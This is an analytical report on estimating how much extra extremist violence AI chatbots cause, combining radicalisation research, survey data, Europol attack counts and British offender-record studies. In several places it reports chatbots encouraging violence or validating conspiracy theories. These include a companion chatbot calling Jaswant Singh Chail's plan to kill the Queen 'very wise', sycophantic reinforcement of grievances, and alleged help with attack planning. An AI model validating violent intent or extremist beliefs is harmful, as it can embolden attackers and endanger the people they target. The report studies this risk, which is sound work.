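# Using radicalisation research to estimate the harm from AI chatbot persuasion

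## What is being estimated, and the terms it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting plausible next words. Hundreds of millions of people use them for homework, recipes, advice, company and argument. In experiments, chatbots can change people's opinions, and some people who planned or carried out extremist attacks had talked to one beforehand. Nobody has measured whether those conversations led to violence that would not have happened anyway. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism legislation, followed the policy debate about generative AI for much of a year and summed it up in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) as "Are we over-reacting? We don't know."

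A rough estimate is still possible, because researchers have studied how extremists came to offend, what the internet and other people contributed, and how far chatbots can change opinions. Combining this research requires distinguishing several quantities that people often treat as one when they discuss "AI radicalisation", so this section defines the terms first.

### The terms

Radicalisation here means coming to hold extremist beliefs and, in some cases, to support or use violence for them. Official and research definitions differ on how far a person must go to count as radicalised. The Home Office's *Prevent duty guidance*, the statutory guidance for schools, councils, health services and other public bodies in England and Wales, uses the word only for people who come to see terrorist violence as legitimate. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study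 by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), applies it earlier, when someone adopts an extremist ideology or a conspiracy theory and begins to build an identity around it. A chatbot that drew a thousand people deep into a conspiracy theory might have radicalised all of them by the second definition and none by the first. The number of new believers cannot be used as the number of new attackers, because most people with radical beliefs never take part in terrorism, and belief is not the main motive for some who do.

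A radicalisation pathway is the sequence of influences, contacts and events that led a particular person to extremist belief or offending. There is no standard pathway, and the Home Office rejects the image of a "conveyor belt". British prison-service researchers classify offenders' pathways as primarily online, hybrid or primarily offline, based on where the offenders were influenced. These labels don't show how strong an influence was, or whether it came from a video, a stranger or a close friend.

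Persuasion means changing what a person believes or favours by communicating with them. Mobilisation means getting someone to act on a view they already hold. *US Violent Extremist Mobilization Indicators* (2025), a booklet of warning signs from NCTC, FBI and DHS for police and the public, uses "mobilization" more narrowly, for behaviour suggesting that an attack may be only days or hours away. The wider sense applies here, because someone can spend months moving from agreement towards action.

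An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. This includes general-purpose chatbots, which many people treat as companions even if the developer didn't intend it. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says. Dukić and colleagues worry about sycophantic companions and describe "closed-loop" conversations, which are private, sustained exchanges in which a grievance can grow with nobody present to object.

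The last term, uplift, is the most important. It is the extra harm that occurs because chatbots are available, compared with the same world without them. Suppose a supermarket opens and sells 500 loaves a day, but its customers would otherwise have bought 450 loaves from the bakery round the corner. The neighbourhood now eats 50 more loaves a day. The supermarket's receipts record all 500 sales, so calculating the increase also requires an estimate of how many loaves people would have bought if it had not opened.

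Some attackers who used chatbots would have attacked without them, because they would have found the same encouragement in an online forum or needed none. The effect of a chatbot also depends on whom the user would otherwise have talked to. If a lonely man confides in a chatbot instead of a recruiter, the chatbot may have reduced the danger. But he might otherwise have confided in a sister who would have talked him out of an attack, and then the harm includes the loss of that conversation.

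### Belief, encouragement and planning

A chatbot might do three things for a potential attacker. It might change a belief, for instance by confirming that a minority is secretly plotting against the country. It might encourage an act, by telling someone who already believes this that violence would be brave or justified. Or it might help to plan the act, by giving information about targets or weapons. A companion chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Before the attack, he told it his purpose and it replied that this was "very wise". ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* describes the case of a Montreal teenager arrested in August 2026, in which police allege that a chatbot helped with planning.

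The estimate covers belief and encouragement but not help with planning. Planning help mostly serves people who have already decided to attack, and estimating its effect requires other evidence about what manuals are already in circulation, how often models refuse, and how much skill an attack takes. Hall lists seven ways generative AI might serve terrorism, from cheaper propaganda to new methods of attack, and similarly treats "chatbot radicalisation" separately from "attack facilitation". He found chatbot radicalisation the hardest for the law to deal with, because encouraging a machine is not a terrorism offence and a machine cannot commit one by encouraging a person.

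The line between persuasion and planning help is not always clear. NCTC, FBI and DHS divide the approach to violence into three stages: motivation, in which people build and voice violent beliefs; preparation, weeks or months before an attack; and mobilisation in their narrow sense. They list seeking justification or validation for a planned violent act as a sign of preparation, alongside buying tactical equipment and watching possible targets. A person at that stage may ask one chatbot for both practical help and moral approval. Planning help belongs in the estimate to the extent that it changes whether someone acts, for example by giving a wavering person the confidence to go on.

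Dukić and colleagues sent ten chatbots scripted prompts on antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant themes and coded about 1,800 replies. The riskier replies reinforced a harmful narrative more often than they directly incited violence, and the most common fault was validating a conspiracy theory. Chatbots may therefore go wrong most often by reinforcing harmful beliefs. Those replies may not add the most violence, however, because one approving reply to someone with a weapon could matter more than thousands of bad answers to people who are only curious.

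### The estimate as a chain

In words, the estimate runs as follows:

*people at risk × the share who have relevant conversations × the share whom those conversations change × the share of these who then act × the harm each act does, minus the harm that chatbots prevent*

"People at risk" can mean a whole population or a small group with extremist sympathies. Either works if every later share refers to the same people. The two are easy to mix because surveys tend to describe the public and case files describe offenders.

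Relevant conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Hall points out that even a chatbot with its safeguards removed mostly responds to what the user brings up. Earlier research reviewed by Dukić and colleagues suggests three ways these conversations can begin. A person may come across extremist ideas while discussing politics, look for confirmation of a belief they already hold, or seek reassurance when they already intend violence. Anyone estimating this link has to decide which of these to count. That choice also affects the next link, because people who arrive by chance are unlikely to respond in the same way as people who arrive with intent.

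The third link is the change that the conversations cause, compared with what would have happened otherwise. This link also needs to be split, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a useful pattern, though it covers public policy, finance and health rather than extremism. Its experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether the tactics work. They also record changes in belief separately from changes in behaviour, with real stakes attached to the participants' decisions. The ISD test measures only how chatbots reply. Researchers supplied the prompts, so there was no user whose mind could change, and ISD notes that little data connects such conversations with action in the world.

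The next term is the share of people who act, which is probably the smallest number in the chain and certainly among the least known. A single figure won't fit everyone, because a committed person whom a chatbot has nudged from hesitation to resolve is much closer to attacking someone than a person nudged from indifference to mild sympathy, who is very unlikely to do so. It makes sense to run the chain twice, once for changed beliefs and once for encouragement, with different people at risk and different chances of acting, and then to add the results without counting anyone twice.

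The harm might be counted in deaths, injuries or attacks, minus any that chatbots prevent. Prevention belongs in the estimate because, in the ISD test, more than half of the mainstream chatbots gave replies that actively challenged or redirected the harmful framing. Whether such replies stop anyone from turning to violence is as uncertain as whether harmful replies lead anyone to it. Both effects depend on what the person would have done without the chatbot, so a chatbot that argued with someone who would have dropped the idea anyway prevented nothing.

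Cybersecurity risk modellers already work this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models each attack scenario first without AI and then with it, and takes the difference as the uplift. It joins the steps of an attack in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on earlier steps. Sampling from the network many times gives a range of estimates and shows which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. There is far less data on extremist violence than on cybercrime, but modellers can still follow the same order and start with the world without chatbots.

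### Two shortcuts

It is tempting to skip most of the chain, and people do so in opposite directions.

One shortcut is to multiply an experimental effect by the number of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment leaves one participant in a hundred newly willing to say that political violence can be justified, and that 20 million people in Britain use chatbots. The shortcut gives 200,000 new supporters of violence. If one in a thousand of them attacks somebody, there will be 200 attacks. For comparison, Hall counts nine terrorist attacks in the UK between the government's counter-terrorism strategies of 2018 and 2023, excluding those related to Northern Ireland.

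The multiplication is correct, but nearly everything else in the estimate is wrong. The 20 million people never had the conversation that the participants had. Ticking a box about violence is very different from committing it. The one-in-a-thousand rate has no source, and a rate taken from committed extremists would not fit people who had changed one answer on a questionnaire. The estimate also ignores what those people would have read or heard without a chatbot. The ISD study's results could be misread in the same way. About one in 30 replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, but the prompts were written to raise extremist themes, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary conversations, such as one about a spreadsheet.

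Scale does matter, but the estimate should start from the number of people who bring the relevant concern to a chatbot, not the number who have an account. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which tested nine chatbots on simulated users with mental-health problems, argues that even a modest risk per conversation is serious because millions of people now bring such problems to chatbots. The equivalent for extremism would be the number who bring a violent grievance or an extremist idea to a chatbot, which must be far smaller.

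The opposite shortcut rests on a doubtful premise. It dismisses the risk from chatbots on the grounds that friends and recruiters radicalise extremists and that online radicalisation is rare. *Prevent duty guidance* reports that government analysts found the online pathway had become the predominant one for a growing proportion of terrorism offenders in England and Wales, whereas the hybrid pathway had predominated before. Some of these offenders were convicted of downloading or sharing material, so the finding doesn't establish how common online radicalisation is among people who carry out attacks.

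Even if the premise held, the conclusion would not follow, because a chatbot can influence someone whose pathway is mostly offline, just as a phone call can. Evidence that personal contact matters more than propaganda may even raise the estimate for chatbots. ISD's earlier work found one-to-one interaction more relevant to radicalisation than broad exposure to violent extremist content, and a chatbot conversation is one-to-one. How far a chatbot can play the role of a friend is an open question, and past records of the effects of websites and videos, most of them from before chatbots were common, are not enough on their own to settle it.

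### Who needs the estimate

Developers need this estimate to decide what to release and with which safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds above which a model could pose severe risks if nothing were done. One threshold, which the company labels exploratory, concerns a model that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI, as in the definition of uplift above.

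When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, though, it may also consider what other companies' models can already do. This second comparison can produce a very different result from the first. One more chatbot in a crowded market might add almost no harm, even if chatbots together add a good deal. If every developer measured only what its own model adds to the harm from everyone else's, the total could go unexamined.

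In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their legal duties. Those who follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate". According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess. The chapter mentions radicalising content later, in a list of examples to draw on when looking for other risks.

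Regulators and legislators must decide whether to act before there is much evidence of harm. Hall found little evidence that Britain needed new laws to deal with an existing problem, but he saw a case for preparing them because isolated people, including children, might be especially vulnerable to chatbots. Dukić and colleagues go further and want online safety law to cover standalone chatbots now. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, call for safety work and regulation that fit the way extremists actually use these tools. An estimate of uplift would show how much violence a given rule could prevent and which link of the chain the rule would have to weaken, though it would not settle which of these positions is right.

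Counter-terrorism bodies have to divide limited attention among many people who cause concern. Britain's Prevent programme asks for a referral whenever someone may be "on a pathway that could lead to terrorism", and *Key principles of Prevent* (2026) accepts needless referrals in order to miss fewer people who need help. A population estimate can't show whether a particular teenager is dangerous, but it could inform how much weight staff give to long conversations with a chatbot about violence, and whether to train them to ask about such conversations. NCTC, FBI and DHS report that relatives, peers and others in a person's community are almost always the first to notice hints of an attack. If someone confides in a chatbot instead of his brother, the brother may notice less, although the agencies also count online service providers among the possible observers.

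These users do not all need the same number. An estimate of a few additional attacks a year might be well below what Google means by severe harm and still be the figure that matters most to a police force.

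## Choosing the outcome and its starting rate

An estimate of uplift needs an outcome to count and a starting rate, which is how often that outcome occurs before chatbots have any effect. There are at least five possible outcomes: a person can hold an extremist opinion, say they would be willing to use violence, commit a non-violent offence such as sending money to a terrorist group, join a plot, or carry out an attack. In a large country, millions of people may hold extremist opinions, while a few dozen at most carry out an attack in a typical year. If chatbots raised each of these rates by a tenth, there would be hundreds of thousands of new sympathisers and two or three more attacks.

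According to *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence*, most people who adopt extremist views do nothing about them or stick to non-violent support such as fundraising and propaganda.

### Opinion and action

The two-pyramids model separates opinion from action. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, propose it in response to critics who said the word "radicalisation" conflates ideas with actions. One pyramid sorts people by opinion, from those who don't care about a cause at the base, to those who sympathise with it, those who think it justifies violence, and those at the top who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The other sorts people by action, from doing nothing, through legal activism and illegal action, to illegal action against civilians. A person's level on one pyramid need not match their level on the other. People can skip levels as they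 move up or down, so the levels aren't stages.

Psychologists have long found that attitudes predict behaviour poorly, especially extreme behaviour. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which about 45 per cent of college students reported suicidal thoughts but only 5 per cent ever attempted suicide. For extremism, they use polls in which at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. They estimate that this represents about 50,000 adults in each country, compare it with the "perhaps hundreds" who took jihadist action, and conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

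That figure is often repeated, but it is rough. "Perhaps hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so the share who act could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 per cent, and the figure has no stated time period. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, also say that fewer than 1 per cent act, but they cite McCauley and Moskalenko, so this isn't a second measurement.

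McCauley and Moskalenko think many people take radical action without radical ideas, for revenge, status, love of a comrade or escape from their own lives. But Wolfowicz and colleagues think radical beliefs probably underlie almost all such acts. If McCauley and Moskalenko are right, a chatbot that only changed beliefs would have no effect on many future attackers, though chatbots might influence them in other ways.

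Wolfowicz and colleagues also object that the model doesn't explain why some believers act and others don't. McCauley and Moskalenko themselves concede that lone attackers pose a difficulty, because some seem to move from outrage to violence without a group. They consider such people rare, but according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 terrorist attacks completed in the EU in 2025.

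The opinions of people who never act could also affect violence. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, their update of the model, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more attention to what people believe the wider public thinks, because this can encourage or discourage violence. A potential attacker may be bolder if they believe thousands would applaud. An estimate that follows each user separately would miss this effect.

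### Extremists who used violence and extremists who didn't

Researchers accepted the distinction between ideas and action long before they tested it much, as Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence* points out. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence*, tested it on 206 jihadist and right-wing extremists from Europe and North America. All supported terrorist violence in principle and had done something for their cause. Half had helped to plan, prepare or carry out an attack. The other half had left extremism without doing so, although some had committed hate crimes and many had convictions for offences such as spreading propaganda.

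People involved in attacks were more likely to belong to a group or movement that relied exclusively on violence and to have access to weapons. Those who stayed out of attacks were more likely to have raised children while radicalised, to have self-control, and to belong to a group that also pursued its aims by non-violent means. Everyone in the study already accepted terrorist violence, so the results can't show how much that belief contributes to attacks, but they do show that several other factors distinguish the believers who take part.

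Schuurman and Carthy chose equal numbers of attackers and non-attackers, so their data can't be used to estimate what share of extremists go on to attack. They also relied on press reports and court documents for many of the attackers, but mainly on interviews and other first-hand material for the comparison group. A trait like self-control may look different in a former extremist's own account than in a newspaper profile of a bomber.

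*More Alike Than Unlike* (Stefanska, 2026) compared violent with non-violent extremist offenders and found few differences. Major mental disorders were more common among the violent offenders. Violent Islamists were more likely than non-violent ones to endorse violence, whereas violent right-wing extremists were more likely than their non-violent counterparts to have a history of violence and antisocial behaviour. A single rate of acting on extremist beliefs may therefore fit one ideology better than another.

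### Factors that matter for opinion but less for behaviour

Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 127 studies from wealthy democracies and calculated separately how strongly each factor correlates with radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The correlations (*r*) run from −1 to 1. Zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means that people with more of the factor tend to be less radical. The selected results below show how much the correlation depends on which outcome is measured. A dash means there is no pooled figure.

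| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling a duty to obey the law | −0.55 | – | −0.22 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Low integration into society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Religious conversion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Peers involved in crime or extremism | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

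A felt duty to obey the law is by far the strongest protection against radical attitudes, but its link with radical behaviour is less than half as strong. Thrill-seeking and low integration also have weaker links with behaviour than with attitudes, and conversion has no link with behaviour. Peers, unemployment and being male have stronger links with behaviour than with attitudes, but the margins of error overlap in all three cases, so these increases are less certain than the decreases. Judging these factors by their links with attitudes would therefore overstate the importance of a felt duty to obey the law for behaviour and understate that of peers.

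The correlation of 0.30 between radical attitudes and behaviour, in the last row, is as large as the one for peers. This seems to conflict with the two-pyramids model, because McCauley and Moskalenko describe the connection as weak. Both can be right, because people with radical attitudes may be many times more likely to act than other people and still hardly ever do so.

None of these figures shows cause and effect. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so radical behaviour may have hardened attitudes as well as the reverse. "Behaviour" also ranges from violence short of terrorism, self-reported in surveys, to terrorist attacks. Readers can use the table to see which factors deserve attention, but not to convert a measured change in attitudes into a number of attacks.

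### How question wording inflates support for violence

Survey estimates of support for political violence in the United States differ by a factor of about twenty. One of the highest figures comes from *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 8,248 adults. It found that 35.6 per cent thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, which included stopping police violence. The survey defined violence as physical force that could cause pain or injury, which would include a hard shove.

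A respondent who rejects 19 of the aims and accepts one counts as a supporter, so a longer list produces more supporters even if nobody's views change. In the same team's figures for 2024, 26.2 per cent of respondents accepted violence for at least one aim when the list had 17 aims, and 32.3 per cent did when it had 20.

Westwood (2022) criticised the answer scales in earlier surveys. Four of the five options on a typical scale counted as accepting violence, and there was no "don't know". Someone who clicks at random on such a scale has an 80 per cent chance of being counted as a supporter of political violence, so if a tenth of respondents did this, they would add eight percentage points to the total. Respondents who weren't paying attention did report more support. An interview with Westwood, *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*, gives the resulting gap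 as 18.5 per cent in existing estimates against a median of 2.9 per cent in Westwood's own.

Kalmoe and Mason, whose work Westwood had criticised, replied that both teams' tests link violent views to partisan politics, so the answers express more than general aggressiveness. That is a fair defence of using the questions to compare people's hostility, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate. Wintemute and colleagues guard against careless answers by ignoring everyone who says violence is only "sometimes" justified, so the long list of aims is the main reason for their high figure.

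People who say violence can be justified may also have another time and place in mind. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, an institute at Ohio State University, describes a survey in which Ryan Kennedy used AI to ask respondents follow-up questions. Kennedy wrote in TribLive that almost 15 per cent said violence could sometimes be justified, but their examples included the American Revolution and the French Resistance. Only about 3 per cent were thinking of the United States today.

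Support is similarly low when surveys name a specific violent act. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, 3 per cent of Americans supported assault for political ends, 2.4 per cent arson, 1.9 per cent assault with a deadly weapon and 1.7 per cent murder. Support for intimidation is higher. In a survey discussed in Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, nearly 20 per cent approved of sharing the location of the politician they most disliked.

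Three different methods give about 3 per cent, which makes it a better working figure than 35.6 per cent. Asking respondents about their own conduct doesn't lower it much. Wintemute and colleagues report that 2 to 3 per cent were very or completely willing to commit violence themselves for or against the government's enforcement of its policies. That would still be five to eight million American adults, nearly all of whom evidently did not commit such violence.

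### Counting plots and attacks

EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks to Europol for 2025. Attackers completed 22 of them, the authorities foiled 20 and three failed. Six people died. That year, police arrested 486 people for terrorism-related offences, and courts convicted 406 defendants and acquitted 99.

About a fifth of the arrests were on suspicion of committing, planning or preparing an attack (96, adding up Europol's categories for all ideologies). In jihadist cases, the most common suspicion was propaganda, with 91 arrests, followed by membership of a terrorist organisation. Left-wing and anarchist groups or individuals carried out 11 of the 22 completed attacks, which were mainly on buildings and vehicles and hurt nobody. An estimate of violence against people would therefore start from about half of the completed attacks.

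Each country uses its own law to decide what to report as terrorism, and Europol's totals leave out other extremist violence. The totals therefore exclude some violence connected with the Com, a loose online network whose members encourage each other to commit acts of cruelty and attacks. These cases could matter for chatbots, because many of the people involved are young and have no settled ideology to be argued into.

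The yearly number of attacks also varies widely. Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* gives 28 attacks for 2022, 120 for 2023, 58 for 2024 and 45 for 2025. With this much variation, five extra attacks a year caused by chatbots would be impossible to detect. Arrests rose from 426 in 2023 to 449 in 2024 and 486 in 2025 while attacks fell, and Europol suggests that effective policing may be part of the reason. A rise in arrests is therefore poor evidence that more people are willing to attack.

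### From sympathisers to attackers

Dividing the number of attacks by the number of sympathisers gives a rough annual rate at which sympathisers act. The EU has about 370 million adults. If 3 per cent of them sympathised with political violence, as in the more careful American surveys, that would be 11.1 million people. If each of the 45 attacks in 2025 had one attacker, about one sympathiser in 250,000 acted that year. The table repeats the calculation with other definitions. The American percentages may not fit Europe, but they show how much the rate can change with the definition.

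| What counts as acting in 2025 | 35.6% sympathise | 3% sympathise | 1.7% sympathise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 completed attacks | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 96 arrests over a committed or planned attack | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 486 arrests for any terrorism offence | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

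The highest rate is more than 400 times the lowest, and only the definitions differ. All of the rates are far below the 1 per cent that McCauley and Moskalenko's figure implies. At one in 250,000 a year, about one sympathiser in 6,000 would act over 40 years. The gap exists mainly because McCauley and Moskalenko counted a much narrower group, people who justified suicide bombing for one particular cause, and compared it with the number who took jihadist action of any kind over an unspecified period.

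Some errors in this calculation make the estimated share of sympathisers who become attackers too high, and others make it too low. The calculation counts every attacker as a former sympathiser, which makes the estimate too high if some attackers never held the belief. Including minors among the attackers but not the sympathisers also raises it, because the surveys cover adults, while at least 130 of the 486 people arrested were 18 or younger. The calculation also misses undiscovered plots and counts a group of attackers as one person, which makes the estimate too low.

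An average also hides large differences between people. Schuurman and Carthy (2025), in *Citizens, Extremists, Terrorists*, found that radicalised people are disproportionately male and more often unemployed than the general population, so people who give the same survey answer are unlikely to pose equal risk. If new sympathisers are less likely to act than long-standing ones, applying the average rate to them would overestimate the number of attacks, even if persuasion experiments accurately predicted lasting opinions.

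For chatbots, the most useful outcome is an attack on people that someone carried out or would have carried out if nobody had stopped them. The number of completed attacks depends as much on police work as on attackers' decisions. In 2025 the authorities foiled 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks and none of the 12 left-wing ones, but this doesn't show that jihadists were less determined. Arrests for propaganda or membership are more numerous and vary less from year to year, but they are mostly for offences other than attacks. Yearly attack totals are unstable, so the starting rate should be an average over several years. The EU averaged about 63 attacks a year from 2022 to 2025, before removing those aimed only at property.

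## What offender records show about the internet's role

The starting rate counts all attackers, whatever influenced them. Records of known attackers and convicted offenders show that plots by people who radicalised online fail more often, which supports some discount to that rate when estimating the harm from chatbots. But these records can't show whether the internet turns fewer people into plotters. They therefore only partly support the argument that one more online influence should add little violence because people who radicalise online seldom carry out attacks, although they are the main evidence for it.

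### The British prison-service study

When someone is convicted of an extremist offence in England and Wales, a psychologist or probation officer normally writes a specialist risk assessment. It describes how the person came to offend and rates 22 factors, such as susceptibility to indoctrination and access to extremist networks. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) used 490 of these assessments in *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, nearly all of those completed between October 2010 and December 2021. The offender was interviewed in 81 per cent of cases, and assessors could usually consult restricted files, so these records are more detailed than the press reports that much terrorism research relies on.

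The analysis covers the 437 people who already held extremist views when they entered prison and whose pathway the researchers could identify. Islamist extremists make up 72 per cent of them and the extreme right 18 per cent. The pathway was primarily online for 108 people, hybrid for 204 and primarily offline for 125. The researchers' earlier study, *Exploring the role of the Internet in radicalisation and offending* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2021), had only 29 primarily online cases among 235. The newer study is therefore a much better basis for comparison, although the samples overlap.

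The share of people who had radicalised at least partly online rose from 8 per cent among those sentenced before 2007 to 92 per cent among those sentenced in 2019–21. It was 41 per cent in 2007–09, 43 per cent in 2010–12, 79 per cent in 2013–15 and 84 per cent in 2016–18. Hybrid pathways were the most common from 2013 to 2018, and primarily online pathways overtook them in 2019–21.

The internet's larger role in recent offender records isn't evidence that it produced more extremists. British adults reported spending about 12 hours a week online in 2007 and more than 28 in 2020, and someone who would once have found a movement through a leaflet now finds it on a phone. Kenyon and colleagues also point out that more recent assessments pay more attention to online radicalisation because awareness of it has grown.

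The last period overlaps with the pandemic, when people spent more time online and met fewer others. But anyone who offended after the first lockdown began would have been sentenced in about October 2020 at the earliest, and courts sentenced only 11 of the period's 64 people from then on. Only about five of the 64 were primarily offline, so at least 30 must have been primarily online for that to be the most common pathway. Lockdown could have changed whether primarily online or hybrid cases were more common, but it can't explain most of the primarily online ones.

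The three groups differed in much more than their use of the internet:

| | Primarily online (108) | Hybrid (204) | Primarily offline (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 16% | 32% | 51% |
| Offence took place entirely online | 57% | 22% | 6% |
| Classed as "lone" | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Part of a group of four or more | 5% | 69% | 86% |
| Earlier conviction for violence | 15% | 17% | 35% |
| Strong signs of mental health issues, neurodivergence or personality disorder | 42% | 13% | 7% |
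| Aged 25 or under at sentencing | 44% | 53% | 29% |

Assessors rated the primarily online group lowest for engagement with an extremist cause, intent to cause serious harm and capability to cause it. The hybrid group was rated highest for engagement and intent, and the primarily offline group was rated highest for capability. Courts later convicted 10 per cent of the hybrid group of another terrorism offence, compared with 3 per cent of the primarily online group and 2 per cent of the primarily offline group, although some offenders were still in prison and had little chance to reoffend. Kenyon and colleagues suggest that the overall threat of serious harm from terrorist offending may be starting to diminish, because the group with the lowest ratings has become the most common.

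### Why 16 per cent is not the risk of becoming an attacker

The study included only people with convictions, and people can be convicted for what they do online without any involvement in an attack. The table therefore doesn't show that someone who radicalises online has a 16 per cent chance of becoming an attacker, or that they are about a third as likely to become one as someone who radicalises offline.

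In the primarily online group, 42 of the 108 people had spread terrorist material, stirred up racial hatred or encouraged terrorism, and another 18 had possessed terrorist material. In the primarily offline group, the most common offences were arson and explosives offences, murder and related crimes, and robbery or assault. Reposting an extremist channel's videos is already an offence and leaves evidence, while a person who absorbs the same ideas from a friend in person may break no law until he picks up a weapon.

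The gap between the groups in the share of attackers narrows a good deal when people whose offences took place entirely online are excluded. That leaves about 46 people in the primarily online group, 159 in the hybrid group and 118 in the primarily offline group. If none of the attackers had an online-only offence, 37 per cent of the remaining primarily online offenders were attackers, compared with 41 per cent of the hybrid group and 54 per cent of the primarily offline group.

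The 16 per cent figure also depends on prosecution policy. If prosecutors brought twice as many cases over online offences, the primarily online group would grow by about 60 people, and the share of attackers in it would fall to 10 per cent even though the number of attackers stayed the same. For the same reason, a growing share of low-risk offenders is weak evidence that the threat is diminishing.

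Researchers can't calculate the risk of becoming an attacker from offender records alone, because the records don't show how many people came under extremist influence online and how many offline, including everyone who lost interest. A video can reach a million people and a recruiter perhaps a few dozen, so online influence may well be much weaker per person than the table suggests and still account for many attacks.

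The figure of 85 per cent classed as lone should also be read with caution, because it follows almost directly from the definitions. Kenyon and colleagues put people in the primarily online group if their assessment mentioned online activity but no offline meetings with other extremists. They classed as lone anyone who had no offline connection with other extremists around the time of the offence. Someone whose only contact with other extremists was through a nightly online chat group would therefore count as lone.

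With this way of sorting people, missing information can also make a pathway look more online than it was. The assessments ranged from four pages to 146, and a short one might leave out an offline contact, such as a radical cousin. The lead researcher did most of the coding. Two others coded a selection of test cases, and the three settled differences by discussion, but the study gives no figure for how often they agreed beforehand.

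### How many plots succeeded

The study compares what happened to the plots of the 137 attackers whose offences counted as terrorist or terrorism-related. This leaves out a few of the primarily offline attackers.

| | Primarily online | Hybrid | Primarily offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 17 | 65 | 55 |
| Plot went beyond planning | 29% | 39% | 66% |
| Plot completed | 18% | 22% | 58% |
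| Plot involved vandalism or criminal damage | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| Plot involved unarmed assault | 0% | 5% | 15% |

Three of the 17 people in the primarily online group succeeded, or 18 per cent. One more success would have raised the rate to 24 per cent, above the hybrid rate. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4 to 43 per cent, so the figures can't show whether primarily online plots succeed less often than hybrid ones. The gap between primarily online and primarily offline plots is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

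Part of that gap comes from the kind of plot. About seven of the primarily offline plots involved vandalism or criminal damage and about eight involved unarmed assault, but none of the primarily online plots involved either. Neither takes much preparation. If no offline plot involved both and all 15 succeeded, excluding them would lower the offline completion rate from 58 per cent to 43 per cent (17 of 40). This is also a fairer comparison for estimating serious attacks on people, which shouldn't include vandalism.

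The comparison also mixes different periods. Primarily offline pathways made up 92 per cent of cases before 2007 and only 8 per cent in 2019–21, so many of the offline attackers were plotting years before most of the online ones. If the police became better at stopping plots over that time, online plots would have failed more often even if the internet made no difference. Completion rates for each period would help to separate the effect of policing from that of the internet, but the study doesn't include them.

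Attackers who died are missing from these records because they were never assessed in prison. Including them would raise the completion rates, but how much each group's rate would rise depends on how those attackers radicalised. To find out, researchers need records from sources other than prisons.

### Jihadist attackers in eight countries

Hamid and Ariza (2022), in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, compiled such records from court documents, existing databases, press reports and 40 interviews. The records cover 439 people involved in 245 jihadist attacks and plots in Australia, the United States and six European countries from January 2014 to January 2021. They include every publicly known completed attack, whether or not the attacker survived, and exclude people whose only offence was spreading propaganda. They therefore avoid two of the main problems with the British comparison,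 although they omit foiled plots that never became public.

In Hamid and Ariza's data, 54 per cent of attackers had radicalised mostly offline and 18 per cent mostly online. Of the 238 mostly offline attackers, 68 (29 per cent) completed an attack, compared with nine of the 77 mostly online attackers (12 per cent). The mostly offline attackers were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to complete an attack. Hamid and Ariza describe the difference as threefold and also give the rates as 40 and 13 per cent, but those figures divide completed cases by thwarted ones instead of by all cases.

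The gap is wider among attackers who acted alone: 60 per cent of those radicalised mostly offline completed an attack, compared with 18 per cent of those radicalised mostly online. But three-quarters of the lone offline attackers had a criminal record or had been in prison, and a quarter had been foreign fighters. In the data as a whole, 34 per cent of mostly offline attackers had a criminal record, compared with 13 per cent of mostly online attackers. Some of the difference in completion rates may therefore come from experience of crime and violence rather than from where the attackers were radicalised.

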